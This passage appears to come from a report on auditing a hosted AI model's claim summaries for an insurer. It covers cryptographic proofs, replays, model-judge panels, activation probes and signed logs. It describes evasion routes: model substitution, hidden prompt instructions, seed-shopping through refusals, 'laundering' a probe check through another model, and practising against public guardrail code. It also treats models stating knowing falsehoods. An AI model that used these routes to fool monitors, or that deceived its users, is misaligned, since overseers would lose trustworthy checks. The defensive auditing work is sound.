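| Test queries | Does the service behave like the promised model? | Ordinary customer access and a trusted copy | The service that gave the reference answers | A few cents per audit | Cheating by a host that recognises the tests |
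| Panel of models | Do several judges accept the content? | The output and the claim file | The judges and their hosts | One model call per judge | An error the judges share |
| Chain of checkers | Is a reported fault real? | The output, the file and the earlier verdict | The last checker | One more model call per link | An omission no checker reports |
| Activation probe | Does the model represent its statement as false? | Activations of the model that wrote it | Whoever labelled the training examples | Almost nothing once the activations exist | A falsehood unlike those in the training set |

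### Which methods can replace each other

One method can replace another only if both check the same property. Proofs, attestation, replays and test queries all check invariant A, so the insurer can choose among them. The choice depends mainly on access. The customer of a closed model cannot replay a request. Attestation, as Song points out, needs particular GPUs, so it does not work when a host uses Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

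Evidence about A cannot replace a check of C. If the promised model attributes one garage's $385 to another, the proof, the attestation and the replay all succeed, and the total is still correct. A probe for knowing falsehoods should not flag the error either, because the model misread the bill and does not represent its claim as false. Only a comparison with the file reveals the mistake. The host's hidden 100-word limit is the opposite case, because only evidence about the computation exposes it.

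### The daily plan

| Stage | Summaries checked | Daily cost | Who acts on an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program checks for B | All 10,000 | Almost nothing | The insurer's software, which requests a new summary |
| Proofs or replays for A | 300 at random | $19 for proofs, under 50 cents for replays | The manager of the host's contract |
| Two model judges for C | All 10,000 | 20,000 model calls | A claims handler |
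| Human review for C | About 510 | More than 42 hours of work | The same handler, who corrects the summary |
| Probe for D | 300, or all with the host's help | Little beyond the replays | A specialist working with a handler |

The insurer should draw the random 300 from everything the host delivered, before any check discards a summary. A cheap substitute model will probably make more arithmetic mistakes than the promised one. If the program checks ran first, they would remove many of the substituted summaries, and the insurer would underestimate how often the host cheats.

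When a summary fails a program check, the software requests another from the host and keeps the rejected version. It has to send a new seed, because the old one would produce the same summary. An engineer should look into any sudden rise in failures, since the host may have changed something. The program checks miss errors the rule doesn't cover, such as a correct amount beside the wrong date.

### Checking the computation

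At Sable's price, proving 300 randomly chosen summaries a day costs about $19, compared with $640 for all 10,000. If the host substitutes another model on 1% of requests, this sample has a 95% chance of catching it that day. If the host does so on only 0.1% of requests, the chance is 26% on any one day but reaches 95% after ten days, at a total cost of $192.

If the model's weights are open, the insurer can use a cheaper check. A host that can supply Sable proofs already serves the integer version of the model, so the insurer can replay prompts on that version itself and require the summaries to match exactly. Replaying is much faster than proving, so 300 replays cost less than 50 cents at the same GPU price. Replaying all 10,000 summaries would cost about $14, but at that point the insurer might as well run the model itself and stop paying a host. Proofs are worth the extra money when the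 insurer has to convince someone else, such as a court or a reinsurer, because anyone with the prompt and summary can check the proofs later without a GPU.

For proofs, Solberg warns that the host must never supply the commitment to the weights or the digest that fixes the model's other constants and tables. A host that supplied the digest could choose the tables. The insurer should calculate both values from the public weights and the published conversion program. It should also convert the full agreed prompt into tokens itself, so that a proof for a prompt with a hidden instruction fails. The host should prove the insurer's summaries separately from other customers' requests, because the verifier of a batched proof needs every prompt in the batch.

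An honest host will occasionally fail to produce a proof because, on some inputs, an intermediate value leaves its permitted range and the integer model gives no result. The insurer can confirm this by running the model on the same input. The insurer should also count how often the host declines a request, since a dishonest host could keep refusing until it received a seed that led to a reply it wanted.

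If a replay fails, the contract manager can spend the $14 to replay the whole day's summaries and find out how many are affected. This check deters cheating and limits the damage, but it takes place after delivery, so handlers may already have used some of the affected summaries. It also misses very rare substitutions and every mistake the promised model makes.

### Checking the content

Two judges from different developers compare every summary with its claim file. The work left for people depends on how often the judges disagree. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 summaries violate C, that each judge catches 80% of those and wrongly rejects 3% of the rest, and that the judges share many of their mistakes.

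| Verdicts | Bad summaries | Good summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 15 | 9,403 |
| They disagree | 10 | 400 |
| Both reject | 75 | 97 |

A handler reads the 410 summaries on which the judges disagree, plus a random 100 on which they agree. At five minutes each, this takes more than 42 hours and requires at least five full-time people. Human review therefore costs far more than the proofs, so an insurer that wants to save money should look for judges that disagree less often without missing more errors.

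When both judges reject a summary, the software requests a new one from the host, but only once. The model may repeatedly get some difficult files wrong, and if the software kept retrying, a wrong summary would eventually pass both judges. After a second rejection, a handler should therefore write the summary.

In this example, 15 bad summaries a day pass both judges. The random 100 will include one of them only about every six days, so the insurer needs a month of reviews to estimate even roughly how many get through. Those reviews should find about five. The insurer can estimate sooner how much the judges' errors overlap by measuring the panel's effective number of votes on old files. If the reviews find more bad summaries than expected, the insurer has to replace a judge or rewrite its instructions.

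### Adding the probe

The replays for A already produce activations, so the insurer can run a probe for D on the same 300 summaries with almost no extra computation. But if only 10 of each day's 10,000 summaries contain a knowing falsehood, the sample will include one about every three days. The probe can therefore reveal a change in the model's behaviour over time, but it will miss most individual cases.

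To cover all 10,000 summaries, the insurer must replay them all or have the host run the probe while generating each one. Most alarms will then be false (see the base-rate calculation for probes), so an alarm should lead to an investigation rather than automatic rejection. A handler compares the statement with the file, and a specialist asks the model about the disputed fact in a separate conversation. Falsehoods unlike those in the probe's training set will still go undetected.

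### Tying the verdicts to the output

The verdicts are useful only if they all concern the summary that the handler will use. Before releasing a summary, the insurer therefore records:

- hashes of the claim file, the prompt and the summary, along with the seed and the commitment to the weights,
- the exact wording of each invariant,
- the version of every checker, including the judges' prompts and the probe's layer and threshold,
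- the verdicts so far and the time.

Every hour, the software puts the new records in a Merkle tree and publishes the root on an append-only ledger, as Avni and colleagues do for each proof-carrying output. Because the records include the invariants, no one can loosen a rule later without detection, either. Replay results arrive later and go into a new record that contains the hash of the same summary.

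The hash of the claim file is useful even when everyone is honest. If a repair bill arrives after the judges have accepted a summary, the file's hash changes, which signals that the software has to repeat the check.

A log like this is enough for the insurer's use if the insurer runs all the checks on its own machines. If the host runs a check, the insurer also needs evidence that the agreed checker judged this particular summary. The Trusted Model Environment, which Duddu and He presented in September 2026, shows how to provide that evidence.

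Duddu and He designed the system for people who want a model to answer questions about private data. One model writes an answer inside protected hardware. A second model, the monitor, judges whether the answer reveals anything it should keep private. The system signs both steps. The first signature, σ_inf, covers the standing instructions, the inputs, the model's weights and the answer. The monitor's signature is

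σ_mon = Sign(Hash(monitor, σ_inf, verdict), nonce).

Because σ_mon covers σ_inf, the verdict applies only to that answer from that model. If someone changes the answer, the inputs or the weights, the signatures no longer match. The insurer could replace the monitor with a judge for C or a probe for D.

It should also add the wording of the invariant to the signed data. KNOX similarly signs a policy together with the inputs that produced it. Duddu and colleagues explain that this prevents anyone from later substituting a more permissive policy. The nonce does not record the time, so the insurer still needs the ledger.

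The attestation signatures added less than 0.2% to the running time, while the monitor took 8.6 seconds to check an answer that had taken 1.9 to 3.2 seconds to write. In nine tests with different models and tasks, the monitor caught between 75% and 98% of the leaks. When the system cannot interpret the monitor's verdict, it treats the answer as flagged, and the insurer should do the same.

An attested check can still be inaccurate. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes attesting programs that screen an AI agent's replies. In 210 simulated attacks that changed the screening code, the attestation or the reply, verification caught every one. But the content-safety check recognised only 54% of unsafe material, and the fact-checker caught 81% of false answers. Jin and colleagues warn against treating proof that a check ran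 as proof of safety. The screening code is public, so a dishonest developer can practise getting past it.

Another weakness of the content-safety check was that the attested program sent its questions to a model through OpenRouter, outside the protected hardware. The attestation could therefore show which service the program contacted, but not which model answered. If the insurer's host runs the judges, it should run them inside the protected machine. Otherwise, the insurer will also have to establish computation fidelity for the judges.

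### What goes wrong without the tie

Suppose the host writes its summaries with a small model, then runs each one through Qwen2.5-32B and applies the agreed probe to the larger model's activations. The small model's activations represent a bill as forged, but its summary describes the bill as genuine. The larger model's activations don't represent the bill as forged, so the probe raises no alarm. The host can truthfully attest that the agreed version of the probe ran on Qwen2.5-32B's activations for this exact summary, but the probe was never applied to the small model, which wrote the false statement.

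Song calls this kind of substitution "laundering". Preventing it requires the probe's signature to cover evidence that the same model generated the summary, as σ_mon does by including σ_inf. Without protected hardware, the insurer can replay the summary with the shared seed and run the probe during the replay.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes attested routers, programs that pass customers' requests on to model providers. The paper verifies the protocol's security properties in a formal model, then removes one check at a time to test how much each matters. Removing either of the two checks that secure the attested connection broke many of the guarantees, including message secrecy. Removing a narrower check broke only the guarantees that relied on it. The insurer can test its records the same way, by leaving out one item, such as the file's hash, and looking for a substitution that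 would then go unnoticed.

### What providers offer

The audit plan depends on how much the host is willing to supply. In September 2026, Ansari published ratings of 20 mechanisms, based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of 22 May.

Ansari rated 15 of them "currently deployable", which means that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, but the technology may not satisfy an auditor. For example, all four providers offer citations that link a reply to its sources. These could help with C, but the model writes them itself, and there is no mechanism for detecting later changes to them. Anthropic and Google sign parts of their models' reasoning so that their own systems can recognise the text, but the signatures do not give outsiders independent proof of its origin.

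The evidence the insurer needs most was harder to get. Ansari expected hardware attestation of model replies to take two to three years. Proofs of inference and a signed hardware certificate for each reply fell into a category that needs five to ten years of research. No provider offered customers activation monitoring. The existing tools mainly protect against misuse by customers. Thirteen of the 20 were adequate against a user with few resources, and none against a state that runs the model itself.

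The rating for proofs of inference is already out of date. Ansari gave it because demonstrations covered only small models and proofs for the largest ones cost far too much. In November, Anthropic's FlashProve and Solberg's Sable extended demonstrations beyond small models and greatly reduced the cost of proofs for the largest models.

For open-weight models, proofs now fit Ansari's two-to-three-year category, which covers technology that exists but still needs integration or scaling up. The older rating is easier to defend for closed models because FlashProve accepts only short texts and Pogorelec describes it as a prototype.

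Signed certificates for each reply also look closer to being available than the taxonomy suggests. The Trusted Model Environment produces something very similar on an existing GPU, though only with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Ansari found no documentation of confidential inference from Anthropic, but Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes research on processing encrypted data that only servers able to prove their trustworthiness can read. This work is still research and doesn't give customers evidence they can request with a reply.

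### How the methods perform together

No published study appears to have run proofs or replays, model judges, and activation probes on the same outputs. The Trusted Model Environment comes closest, because it attests each answer and has a monitor judge it, but Duddu and He did not compare the monitor with a panel or a probe. So nobody knows how many bad summaries would pass every stage of the insurer's audit.

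Multiplying the separate miss rates could give a misleading combined rate, because a probe may miss the same errors as the judges. The insurer can measure the overlap by adding 200 unsupported statements to old summaries, then running the judges and a probe trained to detect such statements. If both judges miss the same 30 statements and the probe flags 15 of those, the probe is a useful addition. If it flags only two of them, the insurer gains little from it, even if it catches half of all 200.
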